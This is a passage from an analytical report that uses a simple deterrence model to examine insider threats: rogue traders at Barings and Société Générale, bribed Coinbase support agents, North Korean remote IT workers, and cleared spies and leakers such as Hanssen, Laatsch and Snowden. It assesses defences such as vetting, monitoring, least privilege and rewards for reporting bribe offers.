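Compulsory leave raises p by making someone else do the employee's work. It is most useful against frauds that need constant attention, as Kerviel's did. His managers asked him four times about his reluctance to take holidays, and accepted his explanation that his father had died. A fortnight's leave can be too short, though. If a fake trade starts in 30 days and the bank seeks confirmation five days before the start, a trader can enter it on the last day at work and be back from a fortnight off before anybody asks the other party about it. The stand-in therefore has to examine the existing trades, and the bank has to block the absent trader's access to its systems.

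Position limits lower G by capping what a trader can win from an unauthorised bet, including the chance of winning back a hidden loss. Kerviel's desk had a limit of €125 million, and his final bet was nearly 400 times that. His manager checked the desk's net position, but it included the fake trades, so it looked acceptable. A limit is more reliable if the bank measures the position from the exchange's records or the cash a trader uses. Barings sent £760 million to Singapore, more than twice its capital, according to The Independent. A firm cap on those payments would have stopped Leeson even if he had little fear of discovery.

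Lighter treatment for early confession lowers the cost of stopping. If confessing costs a trader C instead of L, the trader does better to confess when p, the chance of discovery, is above C/(L + A), where A is the extra penalty for continuing. In the example, cutting the cost of confession from $900,000 to $100,000 makes it worthwhile whenever p is above about 11%, even if A is zero.

The danger is that traders will gamble and confess if they lose. Suppose the first bet has an even chance of winning the $20,000 bonus, and the trader confesses after a loss. The bet then costs the trader $40,000 on average, so it is still not worth making. An employer can therefore be quite lenient, as long as confessing costs clearly more than a successful bet would bring. It should be lenient only towards early confessions, since otherwise a trader can wait to see whether the position recovers.

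Barings would have benefited from even a very generous offer of leniency to Leeson. At the end of 1994 it had about £350 million of capital and a hidden loss of just over £200 million, which it might have survived. Leeson did receive some leniency, but only after the bank had collapsed. *Singapore court sentences Leeson to six years' jail* (Vines, 1995) reported that Singapore's authorities set aside nine of the 11 charges in return for his help with their investigation.

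### What changed afterwards

The Barings inquiry found no need to overhaul British banking law, but it made 17 recommendations to the Bank of England, which accepted them all. It advised the Bank to learn more about the non-banking businesses of the groups it supervised, work more closely with other regulators, and meet the heads of major banks' audit committees regularly. Singapore began requiring futures traders to hold licences and gave its central bank more power to monitor them. The Reserve Bank of Australia concluded that statistical returns would not generally give early warning of trading losses, because the losses build up too fast. The Reserve Bank was already sending specialists into banks to examine their controls.

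Thirteen years later, Société Générale still had no checks in Kerviel's area on cancelled trades, trades with delayed start dates or very large positions. Its inspectors thought such checks would probably have exposed him. The French banking regulator reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million, less than 0.1% of the loss. It criticised poor supervision, weak computer security and monitoring staff who did not focus enough on fraud, according to Hürriyet's *French bank body fines SocGen over Kerviel* (2008).

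Société Générale's new measures included biometric security, which makes it harder to use a colleague's login. But the inspectors had found no evidence that Kerviel used anyone's identity without their knowledge. Checks on cancelled trades would have addressed his methods much more directly.

### Were the ignored alarms to blame?

One objection is that these banks failed because managers ignored alarms, and that the traders' incentives had little to do with it. There is a lot of evidence for this. The High Court found that Barings' managers should have discovered the fraud by the end of April 1994, and it reduced the damages for the auditors' negligence by as much as 80% because of failings within the Barings group.

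In November 2007, the Eurex exchange sent Société Générale two letters about Kerviel's trading. One mentioned that he had bought 6,000 futures contracts, worth about €1.2 billion, in two hours. Managers also heard about two unusually large cash borrowings of €500 million and about accounting anomalies that Kerviel couldn't explain coherently. For two and a half months in early 2007, his desk had no manager, and in March he approved his own main results.

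The objection is right that buying more alarms would have achieved little. But this fits the model better than it seems to, because an alarm that nobody follows up does not raise p. Each excuse that managers accepted also gave the traders evidence that they could get away with unauthorised trading, as the uncorrected errors did for the fictional Thompson.

Incentives also help explain why questions did not make the traders stop. A manager's question may deter an employee who has done nothing serious, but one who is already hiding a huge loss has a reason to forge a document. Managers who doubt an answer and ask the same person for a better one are therefore likely to get a more convincing forgery.

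Managers had incentives too, since a manager whose results depend on one trader has little reason to look closely at that trader's profits. At one point, more than 60% of the revenue of Barings' worldwide derivatives business appeared to come from Leeson's trading, and the bank's draft accounts for 1994 set aside £102 million for bonuses. The profits Kerviel reported made up 59% of his desk's earnings in 2007. He claimed to have made €25 million trading on the bank's behalf, but the bank's inspectors later calculated that legitimate trading could explain only about €3 million of it. Kerviel maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing. Mediapart reports that they denied it, and the inspectors concluded that his superiors had not known how large his positions were or how he hid them.

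French courts reduced what Kerviel owed because of the bank's failings, but they did not excuse him. The Cour de cassation (2021) reports that an appeal court, ruling on his dismissal, held that serious weaknesses in the bank's controls did not make his misconduct less grave.

A bank can act on both explanations by having people outside the trader's chain of command follow up alarms, and by requiring them to get their evidence from someone other than the trader. The staff whose calculations exposed Kerviel worked in the finance division. They kept asking questions after he had answered, and the bank uncovered the fraud within days of their first questions.

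## Bribed support agents and North Korean remote workers

Leeson and Kerviel had well-paid jobs to lose. An outsider who wants inside access can look for someone with much less to lose. Criminals paid overseas support agents to copy customer records from Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange. North Korean IT workers get jobs at American companies under other people's names. Fear of dismissal does little to deter either group, so employers have to rely more on other defences.

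### The theft at Coinbase

On 11 May 2025, Coinbase received an email from someone who claimed to have information about its customers and wanted money to keep it private. In a regulatory filing four days later, Coinbase (2025) reported that the sender had apparently paid several support workers outside the United States to collect the information from systems they needed for their jobs.

The agents copied names, addresses, phone numbers, pictures of identity documents, account balances and transaction histories. They had no access to passwords and could not move customers' money, but the buyers only wanted a list of people to contact while posing as Coinbase staff, according to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025). A caller who knows a customer's balance and recent transactions is easy to mistake for a real employee, and some customers sent the criminals their cryptocurrency.

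The criminals demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused, and offered the same amount as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction. It promised to reimburse customers who had been tricked, and estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million. It recorded $355 million of costs in the second and third quarters of 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Coinbase claims arrest in the $355 million insider extortion scheme*. That is about $5,100 for each of the 69,461 people affected. Coinbase paid $311.2 million in cash during the year for reimbursements and legal costs, according to its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026).

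Coinbase's detective controls had partly worked. In the months before the email, its security staff noticed agents opening records without a business reason, and the company dismissed them and warned customers. It did not conclude that these cases belonged to a single campaign until after the email arrived. By then the agents had sold the data, and dismissing them could not recover it.

Some of the agents worked for TaskUs, a Texas company that runs support centres for technology firms. *Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reports that TaskUs laid off 226 people who worked for Coinbase in Indore, India, in January 2025. A source familiar with their wages said they earned between $500 and $700 a month. Weiss and Roberts's evidence points to a loose network of young English-speaking hackers known as "the Comm". A person who claimed to be one of the hackers said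 his team bribed the agents and passed the data to others who specialised in deceiving customers.

A group of customers suing TaskUs claims that one agent began stealing data in September 2024, received $200 for each picture she took of a customer's account, and sometimes took 200 in a day. Weiss (2025), in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*, reports that the lawsuit also accuses her of recruiting colleagues, and accuses team leaders and managers of taking part. TaskUs says that the allegations have no merit and that it found only two employees who stole data. At the alleged price, each picture would have earned her about a third of a month's pay. Taking 200 in a day would have earned her $40,000, more than five years' pay, so the buyers may not have paid the full price for every picture.

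Coinbase ended its relationship with TaskUs, began opening a support centre in the United States, spent more on detecting insiders and referred the agents to the police. On 26 December 2025, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced that police in India had arrested a former support agent (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025). He thanked the Hyderabad police and said more arrests would follow (The Week, 2025). The announcement came almost a year after TaskUs dismissed its staff in Indore.

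### The lowest acceptable bribe

An insider who is paid in advance keeps the money even if caught. If b is the bribe, an insider who accepts it gains b for certain and loses L with probability p, so the deal is worth b − pL on average. The lowest bribe worth accepting is therefore

b = pL.

This is the G/L threshold from the basic model, rearranged to give the price of a bribe. With a 10% chance of being caught, the engineer who would lose $900,000 needs at least $90,000. A support agent who would lose $20,000, or nearly three years' pay at $600 a month, needs only $2,000. The agent could make that from ten pictures at the price alleged in the TaskUs lawsuit.

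Paying afterwards costs the briber more. If the insider gets the bribe, b, only when nobody catches the attempt, b has to satisfy (1 − p)b > pL. The lowest acceptable bribe rises to $100,000 for the engineer and about $2,200 for the agent. An insider who thinks there is only an even chance that the criminal will keep the promise needs twice those amounts. If the briber pays in advance, the insider may take the money and do nothing.

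The formula gives a minimum bribe. Many people would refuse much larger sums because they think taking a bribe is wrong, but a briber can approach one employee after another until somebody accepts.

The minimum bribe depends on what the insider stands to lose, not on how much the data is worth. In a more recent case, prosecutors charged a Bronx man over a fake Coinbase support scam that allegedly took more than $6 million from over 50 users (Waqas, 2026, *Bronx Man Arrested in $6 Million Fake Coinbase Support Scam*). That case may not be connected to the bribed agents, but it suggests that a successful call can bring in about $120,000 per victim. At that rate, a criminal who pays $200 for each customer record breaks even if one record in 600 leads to a theft.

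An agent who has sold one record has little reason to stop there, because the employer would probably dismiss them for the first one anyway. Chen, Chen and Hong (2022), in *Defense for Advanced Persistent Threat with Inadvertent or Malicious Insider Threats*, get a similar result from a game between a company, an outside attacker and an insider who chooses how much information to sell. The insider always does best by selling either everything or nothing. If s is the share of the company's resources that is still secure, and q measures the insider's risk, the insider sells everything when

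s² − q > ½.

The insider sells if q is below 0.31 when 90% of resources are secure, but only if q is below about 0.06 when 75% are. In this model, the better a company keeps outsiders out, the more tempted its insiders are to sell, because their information is worth more. The exact figures depend on Chen and colleagues' assumption that the insider's gain rises with the square of the amount sold. But the general point fits Coinbase, where criminals could not break into the company's cryptocurrency vaults with the stolen data and used it to get money from customers instead.

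### Low pay and wide access

A company that outsources customer support saves on wages, but its agents may be cheaper to bribe. Suppose it replaces an American agent who would lose $200,000 if caught with a contractor who would lose $20,000. If each has a 10% chance of being caught, the lowest acceptable bribe falls from $20,000 to $2,000. To restore it to $20,000 through better detection alone, the company would have to catch the contractor every time.

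Paying contractors more raises L, but it is expensive. An extra $600 a month for 226 agents would cost about $1.6 million a year. If each agent expected to keep the better-paid job for three years, and could otherwise earn only the old wage, the raise would add $21,600 to their failure cost. The lowest bribe they would accept would rise by only about $2,200, to roughly $4,200.

Limiting what each agent can see may achieve more for less money. Suppose an agent handles 40 customers a day and can open an account only while that customer is asking for help. The buyer then can't choose the richest customers, but the agent can still photograph all 40 accounts, which would be worth $8,000 at $200 each. If the screen also hides balances and identity documents unless the agent needs them, each picture might be worth only $10. The agent would then need five days to earn $2,000, which gives the employer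 more time to notice.

Coinbase also reduced the value of the stolen data by requiring extra identity checks for large withdrawals from the affected accounts. If criminals can steal less from each customer, they can't afford to pay the agents as much. A bribe is possible only when the access is worth more to the buyer than pL, so a company can prevent one by reducing that value as well as by increasing the risk.

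The mass layoff at TaskUs may have weakened deterrence, as false accusations do in the audit game. By the company's account, two people stole data, but 226 lost their jobs. Staff at other support centres who hear about this may conclude that they could be dismissed for what a colleague does.

### The offer to a Tesla employee

In 2020, a Tesla employee turned down far more money than any of these agents could have expected. Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian who had met the employee four years earlier, visited him in Nevada, paid for a group trip to Lake Tahoe, and then offered him $500,000 to install malware on the company's network. The offer later rose to $1 million. According to the FBI's complaint in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Egor Igorevich Kriuchkov* (2020), his associates planned to distract the security staff by flooding the network with junk traffic, steal data,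 and threaten to publish it.

Kriuchkov also tried to convince the employee that he would not be caught. SecureWorld quotes him as saying that nobody could trace the software to the employee, and that his group could make a colleague look responsible. According to Blockchain News, he added that an insider who had helped the group three and a half years earlier still worked at the same company. If such claims had persuaded an employee with $900,000 to lose that p, the chance of being caught, was 1% instead of 10%, the lowest acceptable bribe would have dropped from $90,000 to $9,000.

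The two sides spent several meetings discussing how and when to pay. Kriuchkov said his group had never paid anyone in advance, but he later offered one bitcoin up front, according to International Business Times' *Russian Offers Employee $1M In Bitcoin To Install Malware*. If the group had paid the full $1 million in advance, an employee with $900,000 to lose would have gained $100,000 even if caught.

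Instead, the employee told Tesla, which called the FBI. The complaint attributes his cooperation to patriotism and a sense of obligation to his employer, and notes that he had not asked for payment. Agents arrested Kriuchkov in Los Angeles after he drove there overnight and tried to leave the country, according to the Justice Department's *Russian National Arrested for Conspiracy to Introduce Malware* (2020). He pleaded guilty and was sentenced to ten months, most of which he had already served, to be followed by deportation. SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot* reports that the judge put the offer at $500,000 without mentioning the higher figure.

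The employee's loyalty did more to protect Tesla than any plausible chance of detection would have. But the case is weak evidence of how most employees would respond, because companies seldom hear about the offers that employees accept. Kriuchkov also took an unusual risk by travelling to the United States. A briber who stays abroad and makes offers online has much less to lose if an employee reports the offer.

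### How North Korean workers get hired

An employer knows the real identities of its support agents, including any who take bribes. A North Korean IT worker, however, applies for a remote job under a false identity and usually needs help from people in the United States to get and keep it.

Some workers first get a stolen identity, sometimes from a broker. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, sold stolen American identities that helped North Koreans get jobs at 40 US companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme*. Other workers borrow the identity of an American who has agreed to take part. In one large scheme, helpers also set up companies, such as Hopana Tech, with websites so that the workers appeared to have links with real American businesses.

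Once an employer makes an offer, it sends the new employee a laptop, which goes to the home of an American helper who keeps it switched on and connected to the internet. A house with many of these laptops is called a laptop farm. The helper may install software that lets the worker control the laptop from abroad, as HSToday's *DOJ Sentences 2 Men in North Korean Remote IT Worker Scheme* describes. Alternatively, the helper may plug in a KVM switch, a device that transmits the screen image and accepts remote keyboard and mouse commands. To the employer, the worker seems to be working from an American house.

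The employer pays wages into an account controlled by the helpers, who keep a fee and send much of the rest abroad. Many of the workers do the job they were hired for, and the scheme's main purpose is to collect their wages. The Justice Department says that individual workers have earned up to $300,000 a year, and that together they bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year for North Korean bodies, including the defence ministry.

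The Hopana Tech scheme ran from about 2021 to October 2024. It used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies and brought in more than $5 million. It cost the employers at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other losses. One worker obtained restricted technical data from a California defence company that makes equipment powered by artificial intelligence.

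Some workers steal from their employers as well. In an indictment announced in June 2025, prosecutors accused four North Koreans of taking cryptocurrency worth more than $900,000 from two companies. One of the men allegedly worked for an Atlanta company for about 15 months before he changed its code and took $740,000. Another allegedly recommended a third member of the group to his employer, which trusted the recommendation and hired him.

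### A defence contractor's borrowed identity

In October 2026, John Allen Kurrle Jr., a 62-year-old American defence contractor, pleaded guilty to conspiracy for letting others apply for jobs in his name. His top-secret security clearance made his identity especially useful for government work. Between June and October 2025, his associates made at least 88 applications and received nine offers, with salaries between $120,000 and $190,000, according to *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme* (Kapko, 2026).

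The scheme earned very little. The longest job lasted about three weeks and paid $4,800. Another company hired someone posing as Kurrle to work on a generative AI project for the US military and sent a laptop to Kurrle's house in Virginia. Staff then held a video call to confirm that he was eligible to work, and saw that the man on the screen was the wrong age and did not look like Kurrle. The company dismissed him before he began work on the military contract, but had already paid him almost $2,200 for 32 hours of introductory training.

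Kurrle faces up to 20 years in prison when he is sentenced in January 2027. He accepts that the scheme probably benefited North Korea, but says he didn't know of the connection at the time. If that's true, he may have thought the risk was much smaller. Even so, his actual earnings were tiny compared with what he stood to lose. If he had expected to gain $7,000 in total and put his failure cost at $900,000, his deterrence threshold would have been under 1%. More likely, he expected a share of several six-figure salaries or thought nobody would find out.

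### Whom the law can reach

Being fired does little harm to the worker behind the false identity. About one in ten of the applications in Kurrle's name led to an offer, so a worker who loses a job might replace it with ten more applications. If those take $1,000 worth of effort, a job that pays $4,800 before anyone notices is worth taking even if the worker is certain to be caught. Prison is also unlikely. The four men accused of the cryptocurrency thefts were still at large when prosecutors announced the charges.

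A North Korean remote worker who has held a well-paid job for months has future salary to lose, which may be why some work honestly for a long time. That incentive disappears once the worker realises the employer is suspicious. The FBI has warned that such workers have stolen data and used it for extortion, so an employer should cut off a suspected impostor's access before questioning them.

The American helpers are much easier to deter because they live within reach of the police, under their own names, and often keep the evidence, a set of running laptops, at home. Among the longest sentences, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, who ran the Hopana Tech scheme, received 108 and 92 months in prison (The Washington Times, 2026). Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman whose laptop farm helped North Koreans get hired by more than 300 companies, received 102 months, according to FedAgent's *North Korean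 Remote Worker Scheme Nets Prison Time for Two Americans*. She had charged $176,850 in fees, and the judge ordered her to pay a judgment of the same amount (Fortune, 2025).

We can estimate how likely detection must be for such sentences to deter helpers. The Wangs and four other helpers shared at least $696,000, an average of $116,000 each. Suppose a helper regards eight years in prison as a loss of $600,000 and expects the court to take back the fees. The deterrence threshold is 116,000/716,000, or about 16%. But Matthew Knoot and Erick Prince received only 18 months each. At the same value per year, that is a loss of $112,500, which raises the threshold for a $116,000 fee to about 51%.

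### Comparing the defences

Most of the available defences are useful against either bribery or impostors, but few work well against both.

| Defence | Bribed support agent | North Korean worker |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks at hiring | Little effect, because the agent is using their real name | Can stop the impostor from getting in |
| Control of company laptops | Can block copying of files, but not photographs of the screen | Can reveal or block control from abroad |
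| Narrow data access | Leaves less to sell | Leaves less to steal, but does not stop the wages |
| Rewards for reporting approaches | Raise the price of a bribe and the briber's risk | May persuade people to report a would-be helper or recruiter |
| Prosecution | Raises the agent's failure cost if local police act | Deters helpers more than workers |

The video call in Kurrle's case is direct evidence that an identity check can work, though it would have been more useful before the company sent a laptop and paid for 32 hours of training. A willing helper can defeat a single check by appearing on camera and then letting someone else do the job. Employers can make this harder by checking that the person they interviewed is the one who later joins video meetings. This report has no figures on how many impostors pass such checks.

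Checking remote recruits costs little. The Hopana Tech scheme cost its victims at least $3 million, or roughly $30,000 per company. If a careful check costs $100 and always catches impostors, it pays for itself when more than one remote recruit in 300 is an impostor. A company with sensitive data should check even if impostors are much rarer, because the theft of a secret design would cost it far more than $30,000.

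Laptop controls give an employer a second chance to catch an impostor who has got through hiring. The employer can hand over the machine in person, refuse to send it to an address that does not match the employee's records, and block remote-control software. A KVM switch is harder to detect than such software, since the laptop may treat it as an ordinary keyboard and screen. The clearest sign of a laptop farm is that one house holds machines from many companies, but each company knows only about its own. The FBI recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices from eight locations in October 2024. That is good evidence of how the scheme works, but we can learn little from it about how often laptop controls prevent it.

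Support agents at Coinbase had narrow access to data, in line with the least-privilege approach that Google applies to its engineers, and this limited the damage. Criminals bribed several agents but could not use them to move customers' money. The agents' access was still broad enough to cost Coinbase $355 million. Coinbase reported no other cybersecurity problem that materially affected it in 2025, but one year without a repeat is weak evidence that its new measures work.

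Rewarding employees who report bribe offers makes accepting a bribe less attractive. An employee who accepts gives up the reward R, so the lowest acceptable bribe rises from pL to pL + R. For the support agent with $20,000 to lose, a $5,000 reward raises the lowest acceptable bribe from $2,000 to $7,000. Without the reward, the company would have to raise p from 10% to 35% to get the same increase. The company pays only when somebody reports an offer, although it needs to check for invented ones.

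Reporting also makes it riskier for criminals to look for a willing insider. If each employee has a 5% chance of reporting an offer, a criminal who approaches 20 people has a 36% chance of going unreported. If the reporting rate rises to 20%, that chance falls to about 1%. The Tesla employee came forward without a reward, so money may not be essential, but a support agent who earns $600 a month might need more encouragement. Coinbase's $20 million fund, by contrast, pays for arrests and convictions after the theft. There is no public evidence that it led to the arrest in India.

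Prosecutors are putting helpers in prison much more often. Knoot and Prince were the seventh and eighth American laptop hosts sentenced in five months (Justice Department, *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*). Their operations brought in a combined $1.2 million in wages and cost employers more than $1.5 million to clean up (Daily Security Review, *Two Americans Jailed for Running North Korean IT Worker Laptop Farms*, 2026).

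It is hard to say how many people these cases have deterred, because nobody can count the Americans who turned down an offer to host laptops because of these sentences. Kurrle's associates kept applying for jobs in his name after the FBI's nationwide searches in June 2025 and Chapman's sentence in July, and Kapko reports that the wider scheme still brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The fees that helpers demand would be a better guide to deterrence. If prosecution raises pL for helpers, North Korean workers should have to pay them a larger share of their wages. Investigators could compare later cases with the Hopana Tech scheme, in which helpers received about 14% of the revenue.

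## Leakers and spies with security clearances

A support agent who earns $600 a month has little to lose by selling customer records, but an American who gives defence secrets to a foreign government can go to prison for life. In *Control & Computer Security* (2025), a public conversation with Buck Shlegeris, the retired FBI agent Steve Kelly says that four million people hold US security clearances, which let them see classified information. A few of them spy or leak despite the penalties.

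Robert Hanssen, Nathan Laatsch and Edward Snowden all had security clearances, but they wanted different things and saw the risk differently. The evidence supports only rough estimates of what they were thinking.

| Insider | Gain | Detection probability, as the insider saw it | Failure cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanssen, FBI agent | Money and excitement | Low, and he kept checking | Life in prison |
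| Laatsch, Defense Intelligence Agency | Acting on his political beliefs, and perhaps foreign citizenship | Low, because he knew how the agency watched its staff | Career, and up to life in prison |
| Snowden, National Security Agency contractor | Exposing surveillance he thought wrong | Close to certain | Career, home and possibly decades in prison, reduced by leaving the country |

### Hanssen: watching the investigators

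Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union three years later. He stopped in 1981, spied again from 1985 to 1991, and resumed in 1999. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, calls him the most damaging spy in the bureau's history. He betrayed dozens of people who were secretly helping the United States, at least three of whom were executed. FBI agents arrested him in February 2001, and he received a life sentence.

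Moscow paid Hanssen at least $571,000 in cash, plus three diamonds. The cash comes to roughly $60,000 for each year he was active, which seems a poor return for risking life in prison, but he thought he was unlikely to be caught. He was well placed to judge because he worked in counterintelligence, the part of the FBI that catches foreign spies. In his last years as a spy, he also searched the bureau's case files by computer for his own name, his home address and the places where he exchanged packages with the Russians, to see whether anyone was investigating him. The system could log such searches, but FBI staff reviewed the logs only after somebody had alleged wrongdoing.

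An insider who can check for an investigation can greatly reduce p. Suppose an insider has a 10% chance of coming under investigation, but would notice 80% of investigations early enough to stop and destroy the evidence. The chance of being caught falls to 2%, which is far too low to deter an employee with a 10% deterrence threshold, like the engineer in the earlier example.

Hanssen also betrayed people who might have exposed him. *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs, 2002) reports that he gave the Soviets the name of "Top Hat", a Soviet officer working for the West, because he feared the officer was a threat to him. In 1985 he named three more and described them as risks to his security. That year he also told his handlers that he would eventually like an escape plan, which would have reduced L as well.

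After his arrest, Hanssen told investigators that he "would never have done it" if he had thought the risk of detection very great. He had an interest in blaming the FBI's poor security, but the timing of his spying gives his statement some support. He broke off contact in December 1991 and later said guilt was the reason. The Inspector General doubts this, because exposure had become more likely. The Soviet Union was collapsing, and Hanssen knew that the FBI and CIA had begun a new search for a spy in their ranks.

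He started spying again in 1999 partly for money, as he wanted about $100,000 to stabilise his finances. If caught, he already faced life in prison for his earlier spying, so, like a trader hiding a loss, he could add little to his punishment by continuing, though he could make getting caught more likely. If he would have paid $5 million to avoid life in prison, resuming made financial sense only if it raised his chance of being caught by less than two percentage points (100,000/5,000,000). He had just discovered that the FBI was pursuing an innocent CIA officer, which may have reassured him. He also said that he craved the excitement. In 1993 he had taken a risk that no careful calculation would have justified, when he approached a Russian officer in a garage and identified himself as an FBI agent.

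### Laatsch: an expert on insider threats

Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Insider Threat Division of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the US military with intelligence. In early 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government and offered it classified documents. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, cites a Washington Post report that the country was Germany. He wrote that he disagreed with the Trump administration's values. He also advertised his "intimate knowledge" of how the DIA tracks its users, according to Law&Crime's *Intelligence worker unhappy with Trump admin tried to share classified info*.

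Laatsch attached photographs of two government identity cards, with his name and face blacked out. The recipient government told the United States about the offer, and investigators identified him from other details on one of the cards. An FBI agent posing as a foreign official then replied to him. According to Connor Jones in The Register, Laatsch told the agent that he had thought hard before making contact and that "despite the risks, the calculus has not changed".

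Over about three days in late April, Laatsch copied classified material by hand at his desk and carried the notes out in his socks and lunch box. On 1 May he left a thumb drive with nine typed documents in a park in Arlington, Virginia, where the FBI collected it. The Department of Justice's *U.S. government employee arrested for attempting to provide classified information* reports that a week later he asked for citizenship of the foreign country and said he did not need money. He then copied more documents, and the FBI arrested him on 29 May. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 and faces up to life in prison at his sentencing in January 2027, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*.

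On 10 May, when the FBI had already identified him, Laatsch assured the undercover agent that the DIA could hardly open a case on him in secret, because it would have to change his access permissions and he would notice. He added that he could avoid the "stupid mistakes" that other people make under investigation.

Laatsch's expertise covered only the risk that his own agency would expose him, but the foreign government he approached could do so too. If he put the risk from his agency at 5%, but there was an even chance that a friendly government would report him, his overall chance of exposure was 1 − 0.95 × 0.5, or about 53%. ClearanceJobs compares him with Jonathan and Diana Toebbe, who offered US Navy nuclear secrets to Brazil in 2020. Brazil reported them too. A hostile government would be less likely to turn down such an offer, but an insider who acts on principle may not want to help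 one.

### Snowden: expecting to be identified

Snowden was a contractor working as a system administrator for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In 2013 he gave journalists many secret documents about the agency's surveillance programmes. He flew to Hong Kong before the first articles appeared and let the journalists publish his name a few days afterwards. US prosecutors charged him with espionage offences. He then went to Russia, which gave him asylum and later citizenship.

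The threat of being identified could not have deterred Snowden, whom supporters regard as a whistleblower and US officials regard as a criminal, because he intended people to know who he was. Once the articles appeared, catching him could not undo the disclosures, and he evidently thought they were worth giving up his career and his life in the United States. By leaving the country, he also avoided much of the punishment, as do overseas workers whom prosecutors cannot reach.

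A leaker who accepts punishment may still be deterred by the prospect of failure. Let e be the chance that somebody stops the leak before the documents reach the public. If the leaker loses L either way, the attempt is worthwhile only if

(1 − e)G > L, or e < 1 − L/G.

Suppose a leaker values the disclosure twice as much as avoiding the punishment. The threshold for e, the chance of being stopped, is then 50%, and above it the leaker does better to keep quiet. An agency gains nothing by promising to identify this person afterwards, but it can gain a lot by making the leak unlikely to succeed. Harsher punishment also helps, as long as the agency has a reasonable chance of stopping the leak. If L, the severity of the punishment, rises by half, the threshold for e falls to 25%.

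### Vetting before access

Kelly groups an agency's defences by whether they apply before an insider causes harm, while the person is at work, or after something has gone wrong. Before giving someone access, the agency checks for drug problems, a criminal record and other signs of unreliability. For a high clearance, investigators may check the applicant's history back to age 18 and question neighbours. Applicants list their foreign contacts and old addresses.

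Vetting can keep out even someone who would leak on principle, because it doesn't rely on fear of being caught. It can also raise how much the average hire stands to lose if caught, since it favours applicants with a good reputation.

The weakness of vetting is that investigators have to predict how someone will behave for decades. The FBI's checks on Hanssen found a police officer with a business degree and no obvious problems. The Inspector General thinks that the insecurity and fascination with espionage he brought to the job mattered more than anything that happened to him there, but neither came to light when he applied. Other people change after they are hired. Kelly mentions employees who run into money or relationship problems, or who come to resent the organisation once they see it from the inside. The government can also change, as it did for Laatsch, who joined the DIA in 2019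 and objected to an administration that took office in 2025.

Jareh Dalke worked at the NSA for less than four weeks in 2022. He kept classified material and, within about two months of leaving, began sending excerpts to an undercover FBI agent he believed was a foreign official, according to the Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Arrested on Espionage-Related Charges*. He later pleaded guilty. The Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026) reports that Abraham Lemma, a former IT contractor at three parts of the US government, including the agency that runs its spy satellites, pleaded guilty in November 2026 to conspiring to spy for Ethiopia.

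### Checks that continue afterwards

Kelly therefore advises a large organisation with sensitive work to assume that its vetting has failed and that an insider is already at work. After Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave secret files to WikiLeaks in 2010, the US government began requiring every agency that handles classified information to have a team looking for such people. Snowden's leak came while the agencies were still making these changes.

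When Shlegeris asked Kelly how agencies divide their effort between vetting and monitoring, Kelly could not give a figure, but he thought the general security programme, which includes background investigations, was many times larger than the insider-threat team. He described that team as a small group of specialists with access to many sources of data. A team of that size can follow up only a few suspicions at a time, so it relies on other people to report problems and on software to flag unusual behaviour.

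During Hanssen's 25-year career, the FBI never gave him a polygraph (lie detector) test or asked him for a detailed account of his finances, and it reinvestigated his background only once. Hanssen said a meaningful financial disclosure rule would have deterred him more than any other security measure. He deposited thousands of dollars from Moscow in a savings account in his own name, at a bank one block from FBI headquarters. In 1990 his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, told a supervisor that Hanssen's wife had found $5,000 in unexplained cash. The supervisor took no action, and the bureau had no rule requiring him to pass the information on.

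Financial checks would have been useless against Snowden, who did not leak for money, and against Laatsch, who said he didn't need any. Computer audits can detect people with a wider range of motives. The Commission concluded that an audit programme would "surely have flagged" Hanssen's searches for signs that he was under investigation. An alert for employees who look up their own names in secret case files would cost almost nothing. If staff knew about it, a future spy like Hanssen would have to work without checking whether anyone was investigating him.

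Polygraphs are harder to justify, because so few employees are spies. Suppose 400 of the four million clearance holders were spies, and a test flagged 80% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 320 spies and about 200,000 honest people. FBI leaders rejected random polygraphs in the 1990s largely because they feared such false results. By June 2003, after Hanssen's arrest, the bureau had introduced them. Investigators can still use a failed test as a reason to look further, but dismissing everyone who fails would punish more than 600 honest people for each spy.

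Laatsch's case also raises the question of who watches the insider-threat team. Kelly recommends making the team somewhat independent of the security department, much as a company separates its auditors from the managers they audit. The agency also needs a way to investigate team members without using systems they can see. The FBI eventually managed this with Hanssen by moving him in January 2001 to an attractive job at headquarters, where agents could watch him closely. It arrested him five weeks later.

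### Need-to-know and the two-person rule

Under the need-to-know principle, people with a clearance may see a secret only if their work requires it. This is the intelligence agencies' version of least privilege, and it limits the damage insiders can do, whatever their motive. The FBI applied it badly. Early in his career, while working on ordinary crime in New York, Hanssen spent hours in an unmonitored file room reading about Soviet espionage, and identified some of the bureau's most important sources.

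Tighter access also makes detection easier, because fewer people could have stolen each secret. When Hanssen sent the KGB a box of secret documents in 1985, he warned that "as a collection" they pointed to him. But the risk to him was small, because the FBI kept such poor records of who knew what. After it learned in 1986 that the Soviets had arrested two of its best sources, it set up a team to find out how they had been exposed. The team couldn't establish who in the bureau had known about the two men, so it investigated nobody.

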